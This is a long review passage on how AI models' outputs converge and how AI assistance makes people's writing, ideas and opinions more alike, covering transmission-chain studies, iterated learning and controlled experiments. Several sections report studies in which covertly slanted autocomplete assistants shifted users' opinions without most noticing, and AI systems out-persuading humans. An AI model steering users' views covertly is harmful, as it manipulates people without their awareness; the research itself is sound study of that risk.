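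Those models date from 2024 or earlier. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) gave the unusual-uses test and the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. It compared only models from different companies released at around the same time. On the unusual-uses test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 for the earliest models to below 0.40 for the latest. On the broader set of requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. Both trends held in all 1,000 resamples, which varied the models representing each company. Each model answered each prompt only once. The study also did not control for length or layout, so some of the trend may come from newer models formatting their lists in the same way.

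### Where the shared answers come from

Many researchers blame the narrowing on the later stages of training, in which developers reward answers that raters like. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of hundreds of answers, then scored the same answers with reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training. The models' scores matched the human ratings less closely when people rated several answers as equally good or disagreed about which was better. Training with these models would favour one answer over others that people like just as much, which is one way the narrowing could happen.

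*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested four models at successive points in their training and found that much of the similarity among a model's answers was there before the stages based on preferences and rewards. After the first stage of fine-tuning, in which a model learns from sample instructions and answers, the average similarity already exceeded 0.7 for most requests. The later stages raised it only modestly.

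They then fine-tuned a raw Llama model themselves, using 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors. None of the 30 concerned the five topics they planned to test or used the images they expected to see. For four of the five topics, the model still produced one image most often. They then added one metaphor for each topic to the training examples. When the added metaphor used the image the model already produced most often, that image rose to between 48 and 92 per cent of outputs. When it compared the topic to food, as in "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", the model did not reproduce the new image, and its most common metaphor for time was still a river. It began to reproduce the sandwich metaphor only after the training examples included five to seven copies.

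This looks more like reconstruction than copying. Examples that fitted the model's existing tendencies strengthened them, while examples that didn't fit had almost no effect. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies tendencies from the initial training on large amounts of text. They could not explain where these tendencies come from, since an image's frequency in that text did not by itself predict how often the model would use it.

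### Opinions and values

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares the values of people and AI models. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday chatbot requests and chose among several answers to each. The researchers had written some of these answers to express opposing values: secular or traditional values, and self-expression (an emphasis on individual autonomy) or survival (an emphasis on physical and economic security). They also had 21 models answer the same requests freely and used another model to classify the models' answers.

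In every country, people's scores spread widely around the middle. The models' English answers fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner, which contains only 41 per cent of people's scores. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' answers shifted toward traditional and survival values.

The two groups did different tasks, since people chose among prepared answers while models wrote their own. Each person also saw only 20 of the 60 requests, so chance alone would spread people's averages more than the models'. This sampling effect can't explain why the models' averages were in one corner instead of the middle, but it may account for part of the difference in spread. The models also gave more varied answers when asked to. When the researchers asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, 60 per cent of the sets included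 a traditional answer, up from 15 per cent when they sampled four answers independently.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, tested more basic beliefs in eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They used an 18-item questionnaire, already answered by 5,171 adults, on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. On average the models scored lower than people on all four scales, and they differed less from one another than people do. Only the narrower spread bears on homogenization, because the lower average could at most shift users' outlook, not make them more alike.

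The gloom seems to come from the later stages of training. Llama 3.1 scored within the human range on goodness, safety and aliveness before fine-tuning, but well below it after. This is a single pair of models, but it suggests that initial training and fine-tuning can each set the position of a different attractor. In a second survey, the eight models agreed on about half of 119 positions about human nature, morality and similar topics. Only the two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, endorsed collectivism.

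However, survey answers from models can be unreliable evidence. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites tests in which small changes to the wording of questions and answer options altered the results considerably. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that the point a model treats as politically neutral shifts with the language of the prompt, and that the direction of the shift for a given language depends on the topic. Even so, the narrow spread of answers recurs in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), which finds that models asked to answer as residents of particular countries still lean Western and give much less diverse answers than real residents do.

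### The telephone game

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens to someone else's text when a model reworks it, using the transmission chain, a method from research on human culture. A model received a human-written text and an instruction. Its output then went to a fresh copy of the same model, with the same instruction and no memory of earlier steps, and so on for 50 steps.

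The researchers used six models, among them GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. The three instructions were to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. The researchers ran every combination of model, instruction and 20 varied starting texts five times, producing 1,800 chains and 90,000 texts. Software scored each text on four properties. Toxicity, from 0 to 1, is the probability that a reader would find the text rude or disrespectful. Positivity runs from −1 to 1. Difficulty is roughly the number of years of schooling a reader needs, and length is the number of characters.

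For each combination of model, instruction and property, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's value at the end of the chain from its value at the start:

final value = I + s × initial value

I is the intercept and s is the slope. Suppose that someone took the final text and ran it through another 50 steps. The same line should predict where it would end up. An attractor's position is the value that the line leaves unchanged, which solves x = I + sx. This gives

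position = I / (1 − s)

strength = 1 − |s|

Texts converge on this position as long as s lies between −1 and 1, because each run of the chain multiplies their distance from it by s.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that I is 0.3 and s is 0.4 for positivity. The attractor's position is then 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, and its strength is 0.6. After 50 steps, a gloomy text that starts at −0.5 ends at 0.1, and a glowing one that starts at 1.0 ends at 0.7. The gap between them shrinks from 1.5 to 0.6, and another 50 steps would bring them to 0.34 and 0.58. If the pull were equally strong at every step, each step would close less than 2 per cent of the remaining distance to the attractor (0.982 multiplied by itself 50 times is about 0.4), which would be hard to detect in a single rewrite.

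The formula separates a pull from a uniform shift. If every text became 0.2 points more positive, the slope would be 1 and the strength 0. But strength measures only how little the final text depends on the initial one, so it can be high even when the texts remain varied. If the final texts were widely scattered and unrelated to the initial ones, the slope would be 0 and the strength 1, the highest possible value. Detecting a loss of variety therefore also requires measuring how spread out the final texts are.

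The fitted line had an attractor in every combination. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and its variety clearly did collapse, with texts quickly clustering near zero. More open-ended instructions produced stronger attraction, with "continue" the strongest, followed by "take inspiration" and then "rephrase". When models only rephrased, the spread of positivity hardly changed. The ordering of the instructions is partly built into the tasks, since a model told to keep the meaning has to keep much else with it, while a text that 50 models have continued in turn may have little to do with its beginning. Still, it suggests that a user who asks for an essay is more exposed to a model's tendencies than one who asks for a light edit.

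Attractors differed between models. Texts grew shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama, and longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral. With both Llama models, the distribution of positivity split into two peaks. A straight line can't represent that case properly because it has only one fixed point, which may fall between the peaks, where there are few texts. Henrich and Boyd's argument that weak selection can decide the outcome requires at least two attractors, so it would be useful to know how often chains split this way.

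Perez and colleagues also compared the raw and fine-tuned versions of two models. Fine-tuning moved the length attractor toward shorter texts and the difficulty attractor toward harder ones. It strengthened attraction for toxicity and weakened it for difficulty. The team suggests that fine-tuning strengthens an attractor when people largely agree on what they want, as they do about rudeness, and weakens it when tastes differ. Two models are too few to confirm this, but it would mean that developers can adjust a factor of attraction.

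Testing models on a single step can also rank them wrongly. When the models were told to take inspiration from the text they received, Mistral's texts were less toxic than those of the smaller Llama model after the first step, but by the ninth step Llama's were much less toxic. Developers mostly test and train models on single exchanges, so they could miss such a reversal.

### Chains with newer models

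All six of those models are now old. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran a longer telephone game with Gemini 3.0 Flash, using 100 steps and 100 runs for each starting text. In one experiment they wrote ten passages that gave the same facts about artificial sweeteners and weight, in tones ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. The passages began between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness, and they all finished near 4.4. The variance among them fell by 98.5 per cent.

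The cautious half of the passages and the confident half began 3.06 points apart and finished 0.25 apart, which is a slope of about 0.08, or a strength of about 0.92 over the whole chain. The passages were pulled toward a point rather than all shifted in one direction, since cautious ones became more assertive and assertive ones became more cautious.

Another passage described three views about how organisations should handle personal data, without favouring any. After 100 steps, the texts retained on average fewer than one of the three views, and only 59 per cent still acknowledged that the choice involved trade-offs. They increasingly presented the issue as a framework with pillars or principles, and less as something people disagree about, but they did not become much more partisan. Readers of such texts would learn less about which opinions exist, though they might not be pushed toward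 any of them.

The instruction to share "the important parts" of the text each model received probably exaggerated these losses, because it encouraged the models to cut. A news story in the same study shrank from 195 words to about 50. A chain of full rewrites might keep more of the original.

Repeated rewriting doesn't always make text converge either. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rephrase sentences or translate them into another language and back. Some runs eventually cycled through a handful of sentences, but others were still producing new ones when the experiment stopped. Repetition could raise or lower variety, depending on the starting sentence and on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words.

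In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of a model debate a controversial topic, such as a social policy, for 20 turns instead of rewriting text. Different models' debates began alike, then drifted into regions characteristic of each model. Each of the eight models' debates were closer to one another than to the nearest other model's region. When two different models debated, each moved toward the other's region, but by different amounts, with Claude Haiku shifting its partners strongly and GPT-4.1 nano shifting easily toward its partners.

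So models can write similar answers to a single question and still have different attractors over a long exchange. People who use different assistants could therefore form separate clusters, each internally uniform. But several models seem to share some attractors. Lopez-Sola and colleagues let models talk to copies of themselves and found that several drifted into the mixture of gratitude and spiritual language that Anthropic had first reported in its Claude models.

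Loops that alternate between text and images also converge. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a paper about models that repeatedly rewrite computer programs, cites work by Hintze and colleagues as an example. In their loops, one model draws an image from a description, another describes the image, and the first model then draws from the new description. The images tended to become generic scenes.

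### What survives retelling

In 2023, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield used chains of LLM retellings to study which parts of a text survive, which average scores for tone or difficulty don't show. According to Perez and colleagues' summary, the models showed several of the content biases that psychologists had found in people. They tended to keep information that was negative, fitted gender stereotypes, or concerned threats and social relationships. Perez and colleagues also cite other LLM chains that, unlike human chains, showed a strong bias toward factual information.

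Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details in their news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. About nine were left after 100 steps, and most of the loss came in the first 20. The city's name survived in every run, while quotations, percentages and hedges usually vanished within three steps. A hedge could disappear while the claim it qualified remained, which would make a guess look like a fact.

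This is selection if one counts details and transformation if one counts whole texts, as when a person learns only some of another's stories. But selection among details can only remove things, so it can't explain why cautious passages about sweeteners became more assertive, or why the account of three views gained pillars that were not in the original. The models had to add their own wording to make these changes.

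### Drift toward prior expectations

Bayesian iterated learning offers a more general explanation of why chains converge. In this theory each learner begins with a prior, meaning a set of expectations about what is likely. The learner sees some examples from the previous learner and combines them with the prior by Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a hypothesis, such as a rule of grammar, d is the examples, and P(h) is the prior probability of the hypothesis. The learner adopts a hypothesis with the probability given by this formula, then produces examples for the next learner. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish showed in 2007 that, if all the learners share a prior, the probability that a learner adopts h approaches P(h) as the chain gets longer, whatever the first learner believed.

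Suppose there are two grammars, A and B, and every learner's prior gives A a probability of 80 per cent. Each learner hears one sentence, which reflects the speaker's grammar 90 per cent of the time. A learner who hears a sentence typical of B has only a 69 per cent chance of adopting B, because the prior favours A. If the first speaker uses B, the first learner has a 37 per cent chance of adopting A. The chance of adopting A rises to 77 per cent by the fifth learner and levels off at 80 per cent.

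A chain like this doesn't have to end in uniformity. Across many chains, a fifth of the speakers would still be using B at any given time. The loss of variety depends on how narrow the shared prior is, so a model with a broad prior could rewrite texts indefinitely and still leave a varied collection. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies the same theory to models retrained on their own output.

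Perez and colleagues avoid the language of priors because it assumes that LLMs have expectations as people do. Their regression doesn't need that assumption, but without it, the regression can't explain why an attractor lies where it does. The theory of iterated learning suggests looking for the explanation in what a model would produce with very little input. The river metaphors fit this well, since they appeared in response to a bare request and persisted when the training examples favored other metaphors.

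### Chains without people

None of these chains includes a person. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked people to read the final texts, but those readers did not pass anything on. The readers found the texts more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer of the facts. In ordinary use, a person writes the request, often supplies a draft, and decides what to do with the result.

A person's edits between the assistant's rewrites can make a large difference even when they are modest. Suppose one writer likes emails at 90 on a 100-point scale of formality and another likes them at 20, and an assistant moves each draft 30 per cent of the way toward 50. If the output keeps going straight back into the assistant, both emails end up at 50. But if each writer moves the draft 30 per cent of the way back toward their own taste after every rewrite, the emails settle at about 74 and 32, and the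 gap between them shrinks only from 70 points to about 41.

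## Controlled experiments on writing and ideas

An assistant can give thousands of people nearly the same answer without making their work more alike, because they may ignore the answer or change it a great deal. To test whether their work does become more alike, researchers have some participants write or brainstorm with an assistant and others work alone, then compare the variety within each group. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 19 studies that compared people working with and without AI. They concluded that AI use makes people's ideas, designs and texts more similar to one another, though the average effect is small.

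### The average effect

The conference version of their analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a pooled effect of d = 0.334. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary within a group. If similarity scores follow bell curves of the same width in both groups, a random score from the AI-assisted work would be higher than one from the unaided work about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if AI had no effect.

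The 19 studies supplied 61 results, about three each. Results from the same study tend to agree because they often share participants and methods, so treating all 61 as independent would make the average look more certain than it is. De Rooij and Biskjaer avoided this by using a three-level model, which estimates separately how much results vary within studies and between them.

The effect also varied with the task. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that it was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip. That is a little surprising, because Wenger and Kenett found that models' lists of unusual uses were much more alike than people's. So how much users converge probably doesn't depend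 only on how uniform the model's answers are.

Publication bias could inflate this average, since researchers and journals may favor studies that find homogenization over studies that find none. De Rooij and Biskjaer report that publication bias does not explain their result. However, statistical checks for missing studies can easily fail to detect a problem when there are only 19 studies, so some inflation remains possible.

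People still have a good reason to use the tools. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), an earlier meta-analysis of 28 studies and 8,214 participants, found that people who worked with AI produced slightly more creative work than people who worked alone.

### Story ideas from GPT-4

In one of the best-known experiments in this field, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Of these, 95 wrote without help, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. Most of those who could ask did so, with 82 people requesting an idea in the one-idea group and 93 in the five-idea group, where the average was 2.55 ideas per writer.

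Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had had help. They rated stories from the one-idea group 5.4 per cent higher for novelty than unaided stories, and those from the five-idea group 8.1 per cent higher. For usefulness, which included how well the story suited its audience and whether a publisher might develop it into a book, the gains were 3.7 and 9.0 per cent. Nearly all the benefit went to writers who had done badly on a test of listing ten unrelated words. The most creative writers' stories scored well with or without the ideas.

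To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser turned each story into an embedding and compared it with the average embedding of all the other stories in its group. They multiplied the cosine similarity by 100 to get a scale from 0 to 100. Stories in the one-idea group scored 0.87 points higher than unaided stories, and those in the five-idea group scored 0.72 points higher.

They also express these increases as 10.7 and 8.9 per cent of the range of scores among the unaided stories. The most typical unaided story scored 8.10 points higher than the least typical one, and 0.87 is 10.7 per cent of 8.10. The percentages do not mean that the stories became about a tenth more alike. A range depends only on the two most extreme stories and tends to widen as a sample grows, so the same increase of 0.87 points would probably have been a smaller percentage in a larger experiment.

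The stories in both AI groups were also more than 4 points closer to the AI's idea than unaided stories were to a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic. Staying close to an AI idea makes writers converge only if the ideas they receive resemble one another, as a single model's answers to one request usually do. This resemblance may be why access to five ideas instead of one made little difference to similarity.

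Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma. Each writer gets a better story by using the AI, while readers get a narrower range of stories.

In *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the two researchers and their co-authors also report the same combination in studies of caption contests and collaborative storytelling. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that Meincke and co-authors reanalyzed data from earlier experiments on ChatGPT and creativity. They found that participants who had used the chatbot were more likely to give overlapping answers, often in strikingly similar language, although they had worked independently.

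### Suggestions inside the text

Doshi and Hauser's writers received an idea before they began. Many assistants instead suggest words while a person is writing, so the finished text contains sentences from both the person and the assistant. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write argumentative essays alone, with suggestions from GPT-3, or with suggestions from InstructGPT. GPT-3's developers had trained it only to predict text, while InstructGPT was a version they had trained further with human feedback.

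Padmakumar and He found that essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than essays written alone, while essays written with GPT-3 were not. When they separated the words people typed from the words the model supplied, the loss of variety came mainly from InstructGPT's words. The words people typed were about as varied as in essays written alone.

The essays became more alike because similar text from the model replaced part of what the participants would otherwise have written. Their own sentences showed no sign of moving toward the model's, so essays can become more uniform without any change in the people who write them.

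The comparison between the two models fits the common view that later training narrows a model's answers, but it can't show which stage of training is responsible. InstructGPT was trained on both sample answers and people's preferences, and Fortier and colleagues found that in other models the sample answers accounted for most of the similarity.

The share of the work that people do themselves matters in fiction too. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed stories along chains in which each participant planned, wrote, reviewed or revised. All-AI chains produced stories that readers found more creative than those from all-human chains, but the stories were less varied. People more often cut or substantially changed what they received, while the AI agents tended to keep and elaborate on it. Adding one person to an otherwise all-AI chain could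 restore some variety, depending on the person's role.

### Indian and American writers

If everyone moves toward the same style, people who start far from that style change the most. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) tested this in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about culturally familiar subjects with or without autocomplete suggestions from an AI model.

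*AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (刘, 2026), a news article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the suggestions made writing more alike within each country. They also made Indian and American writing more similar, mostly because the Indian participants began to write more like Americans. Descriptions of Diwali, for example, became generic and lost detail. The tool also saved the Americans more time than it saved the Indians.

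The pull equation from the models of reconstruction shows how one attractor could produce all of these results. Suppose that style varies along a scale from 0 to 100, that American writers average 35 and Indian writers 60, and that the suggestions pull everyone 30 per cent of the way toward 30. The Indian average moves 9 points, to 51, while the American average moves only 1.5 points, to 33.5. The gap between them shrinks from 25 points to 17.5, and variety within each country also falls.

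The numbers are invented, and other processes would give a similar result. For example, Indian writers might have accepted suggested phrases that they would never have typed. The texts alone can't show whether these writers came to prefer the American style or only found it quicker to accept the suggestions.

### After the assistant is gone

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ChatGPT's effects on 61 students lasted after they stopped using it. Every day for a week, the students spent three minutes listing creative uses for an everyday object and then proposed new features for a product, such as virtual-reality glasses. Everyone worked alone on the first and last days. On the five days in between, 31 students used ChatGPT with GPT-4 and the other 30 did not. Thirty days after the experiment, the students listed uses for a sponge, again without help.

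On the five assisted days, the ChatGPT group's ideas scored higher for novelty and usefulness. This advantage had largely disappeared by day 7. The paper's text reports no difference in novelty at the 30-day follow-up, but one of its tables shows a significant lead for the ChatGPT group.

The researchers measured similarity with embeddings. They also placed the answers on a two-dimensional map and calculated the area of an ellipse around each group's answers, which shrinks as the answers cluster. These are the results for the task of listing uses, with the five assisted days averaged:

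| | Similarity, no ChatGPT | Similarity, ChatGPT group | Area, no ChatGPT | Area, ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (nobody assisted) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Days 2–6 (one group assisted) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Day 7 (nobody assisted) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Day 30 (nobody assisted) | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The two groups differed by about 0.13 in similarity while one group had ChatGPT. The difference was 0.03 the next day and 0.06 a month later. Liu and colleagues conclude that homogenization persists and that people kept giving "AI-like responses" without the AI.

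The evidence for a lasting effect is thin. It depends mostly on one three-minute task about sponges, because on day 7 the areas were equal and the product proposals were almost equally similar in the two groups (0.62 and 0.60). It's also odd that the difference in similarity doubled between day 7 and day 30, since one would expect a habit picked up in five days to fade. Chance may explain part of this. The 31 students in the ChatGPT group form 465 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because one student with unusual answers affects 30 of them. The paper does not explain how its significance test allowed for this, and it gives no standardised effect size for similarity.

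Even if the difference is real, a change in either group could have caused it. The control group had five more days of practice in thinking up uses unaided, which might have made their later answers more varied. The similarity score compares students' answers with one another, so showing that the answers were AI-like would have required comparing them with ChatGPT's own.

De Rooij and Biskjaer also looked at the few studies in their set that gave people new tasks after they had stopped using AI. Together, these studies suggested that some homogenization carries over, but the two researchers told Dolan that the evidence is preliminary.

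### What random assignment establishes

People who choose to use ChatGPT in everyday life may already write more alike than people who avoid it, or they may have more routine things to write. In their experiment, Doshi and Hauser randomly chose which writers could ask for an idea, so the groups probably didn't differ much beforehand. Access to the ideas is therefore the most plausible reason why stories from the groups with access were more similar.

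It is harder to say which feature of the ideas mattered. Psychologists have long known that seeing an example narrows what people think of next, an effect they call fixation, and de Rooij and Biskjaer think their results strongly resemble it. Doshi and Hauser didn't give any group story ideas written by people, so their experiment can't separate the effect of AI ideas from the effect of getting any idea at all. The distinction matters because people who don't ask an assistant often ask a friend or search the web.

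Participants in these experiments also had little reason to be different. Doshi and Hauser offered no bonus for a creative story, but a novelist or an advertiser may lose money by sounding like everyone else. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes what its authors believe to be the first experiment to vary participants' incentives while they write with generative AI. Participants could prompt the AI repeatedly, edit its text and choose what to keep, which is closer to how people use assistants outside experiments.

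Most of the experiments described here gave everyone in a group the same model, which may not matter much, since models from different companies give similar answers. They also used short tasks, and writing an eight-sentence story for strangers is very different from writing a letter to a friend or working on a thesis for a year. The tasks asked for ideas and texts rather than opinions or values.

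A newer difficulty is that people in the unaided group may secretly use AI. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, recruited 614 people online for a mathematics experiment, and only 315 passed their checks for attention and authenticity. They think the spread of automated agents on recruitment sites probably explains much of the high failure rate. If some of the supposedly unaided work comes from AI, it will resemble the assisted work, and the experiment will underestimate how much AI homogenizes people's work. Experiments from 2022 and early 2023 are less likely to have this problem, but they tested models that few people still use.

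### Wording and ideas

Nearly all these results depend on embeddings, and two texts can score as similar even when they express different ideas, as Schaeffer and colleagues found for models' answers. In Doshi and Hauser's data, unaided stories had an average similarity of almost 83 out of 100 to a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic. With a baseline that high, a rise of less than one point could come from a few shared plots or a slightly more uniform style. Readers also found the stories from the five-idea group better written. If polished prose is more uniform than clumsy prose, some of the extra similarity might reflect better writing.

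Liu and colleagues also tried to isolate wording by counting shared strings of characters, as plagiarism detectors do. On the sixth day, the product proposals of the ChatGPT group shared on average 209 repeated strings, compared with 64 in the other group. But long texts share more strings than short ones even when they have nothing else in common, and the researchers do not mention correcting for length. If ChatGPT made the proposals longer, which seems likely, part of the difference is due to length rather than homogenization.

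Johnson, Duckworth and Green propose that AI makes the words in a text more varied while making the ideas more alike. Their analysis of college application essays fits this, and three controlled experiments gave causal evidence for it. If they are right, a researcher who measured only vocabulary would conclude that AI increases diversity, even though the ideas had become more similar.

This also complicates the theoretical question, because a pull toward shared ideas and a pull toward shared phrases would be two different attractors, with different positions and strengths. A single similarity score mixes the two, so it can show that texts have become more similar without showing which attractor they have moved toward. Having people sort the answers by idea would avoid much of this problem, and in some of the studies that de Rooij and Biskjaer pooled, experts judged how varied the meanings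 were.

### Experiments that found no loss, or a gain

Padmakumar and He found no statistically significant loss of variety among participants who used GPT-3, although the effect may have been too small for their experiment to detect. Some researchers have reduced the loss by changing how assistants work. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) used assistants with varied personas, and Kumar and colleagues gave each writer two assistants with different roles.

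*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, reports the clearest gain in diversity. More than 800 people from over 40 countries read example ideas for new uses of an everyday object, then added one of their own. Their ideas became examples for later participants in the same condition. Depending on the condition, ChatGPT had written none, a few or many of the examples, and people had written the rest. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, participants' ideas were more diverse and their diversity grew faster, but the individual ideas were no more creative than in the other conditions.

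This result may not contradict Doshi and Hauser's, because the two experiments make different comparisons. Doshi and Hauser compared people who could see AI ideas with people who saw no ideas, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues compared people who saw AI ideas with people who saw other people's ideas. If seeing any example narrows what people think of, AI ideas might make people's work more uniform than it would be without examples, but still more varied than if they saw only one another's ideas.

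The participants in this experiment also had to come up with their own idea after reading the examples, rather than accept a finished text. They added their ideas to a shared, changing collection, so an unfamiliar idea from ChatGPT could lead one person to a new thought and then reach others through that person's answer. Most experiments on homogenization don't include this kind of spread, because their participants never see one another's work.

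## Controlled experiments on opinions and values

In Padmakumar and He's experiment, essays became more alike, but the participants' own sentences did not. To learn whether assistants make people's views more alike, researchers have to compare how much opinions differ with and without AI, and very few have done so. Most experiments on AI and opinion measure only whether the average view moved, though some give indirect evidence about the spread of views.

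### Writing with a biased assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others wrote with GPT-3, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the model argue in favour of social media for one group and against it for another.

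People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5 per cent whole from the model.

Everyone then answered a survey without the assistant. Thirty-five per cent of those who had written alone said that social media is good for society, compared with 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant. Opinions shifted by d = 0.22 with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, less than half the shift in what people wrote (about 0.5).

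Jakesch and colleagues compared average opinions, not their spread, but their results allow a rough estimate of how such assistants would affect the spread in a population. If everyone used the favourable assistant and moved by the same amount, the spread would not change. If half the population used each assistant, the two halves would move apart, and the variance of opinion would rise by about 4 per cent.

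Few participants noticed the slant. The suggestions seemed unbalanced or unreasonable to 10 per cent of those whose assistant shared their opinion and 30 per cent of those whose assistant contradicted it. These figures depend on what participants said at the end about their earlier opinions, and the assistant had slightly affected those answers.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later autocomplete experiments by members of the same group. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with writing without suggestions. Showing people a list of the model's arguments before they wrote had a weaker effect. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent of participants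 who accepted no suggestions, so people can move toward an assistant's position without copying its words.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the model continued with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. People who saw such suggestions moved toward the model's side, while those who wrote alone did not.

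About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but both groups' opinions shifted just as much.

Warnings can work in other settings. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk people out of economic misconceptions. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants had first been told that its training data favoured the opposing party. Warning people that a tool sides with their opponents may put them on guard more than warning them that it is biased, or people may be more sceptical in conversation than while writing.

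It is unclear how long the effect of autocomplete lasts. 刘 reports that it still showed in surveys weeks later. But Dolan says that the researchers measured only short-term effects, and that the gap of several weeks was between the first survey and the writing task.

The experiments support the claim that one biased assistant can shift many people's views in the same direction. This is narrower than Naaman's statement to Science News that AI can homogenize people's thoughts as well as their words.

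### When persuasion makes people more alike

Whether persuasion homogenizes depends on where it moves people who start in different places. Suppose that Ana and Ben rate a policy from 0 to 100. Ana opposes it and gives it 20, while Ben supports it and gives it 80. Each then talks to an assistant that moves them in one of four ways:

| What the assistant does | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 80 | 60 |
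| Argues for the policy with both, moving each 10 points | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Argues against each person's view, moving each 10 points | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Argues for each person's view, moving each 10 points | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| Draws both a quarter of the way toward 60 | 30 | 75 | 45 |

Ana ends at 30 in three of these cases, but the gap between her and Ben differs in each. A researcher who followed only Ana, or only people who started out opposed, could not tell the cases apart.

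Arguing for the policy with everyone leaves the gap between Ana and Ben unchanged only while both can still move up the scale. Ben can gain at most 20 points, so if the same persuasion went on long enough, Ana would catch up with him near 100. Persuading everyone toward one end of a scale therefore makes their views converge once enough people approach that end.

The last row repeats the pull equation, and this case matters most for ordinary assistants. Different companies' models give similar answers to questions about values. If users moved toward those answers, they would become more alike, but this would require the assistants to take the same position with everyone.

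*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, a 2025 experiment, shows why that condition matters. Participants agreed with the AI on half of the opinion questions beforehand, by design, and on 65.2 per cent after reading its answers. If an AI gave everyone in an evenly split population the same answer to a question and 65.2 per cent ended up agreeing with it, the chance that two random people disagree would fall from 50 to about 45 per cent. If it instead gave each answer to a random half of the people, the population would remain evenly split, even though just as many people would agree with the AI.

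### Open persuasion

AI models that openly try to persuade people are very good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again.

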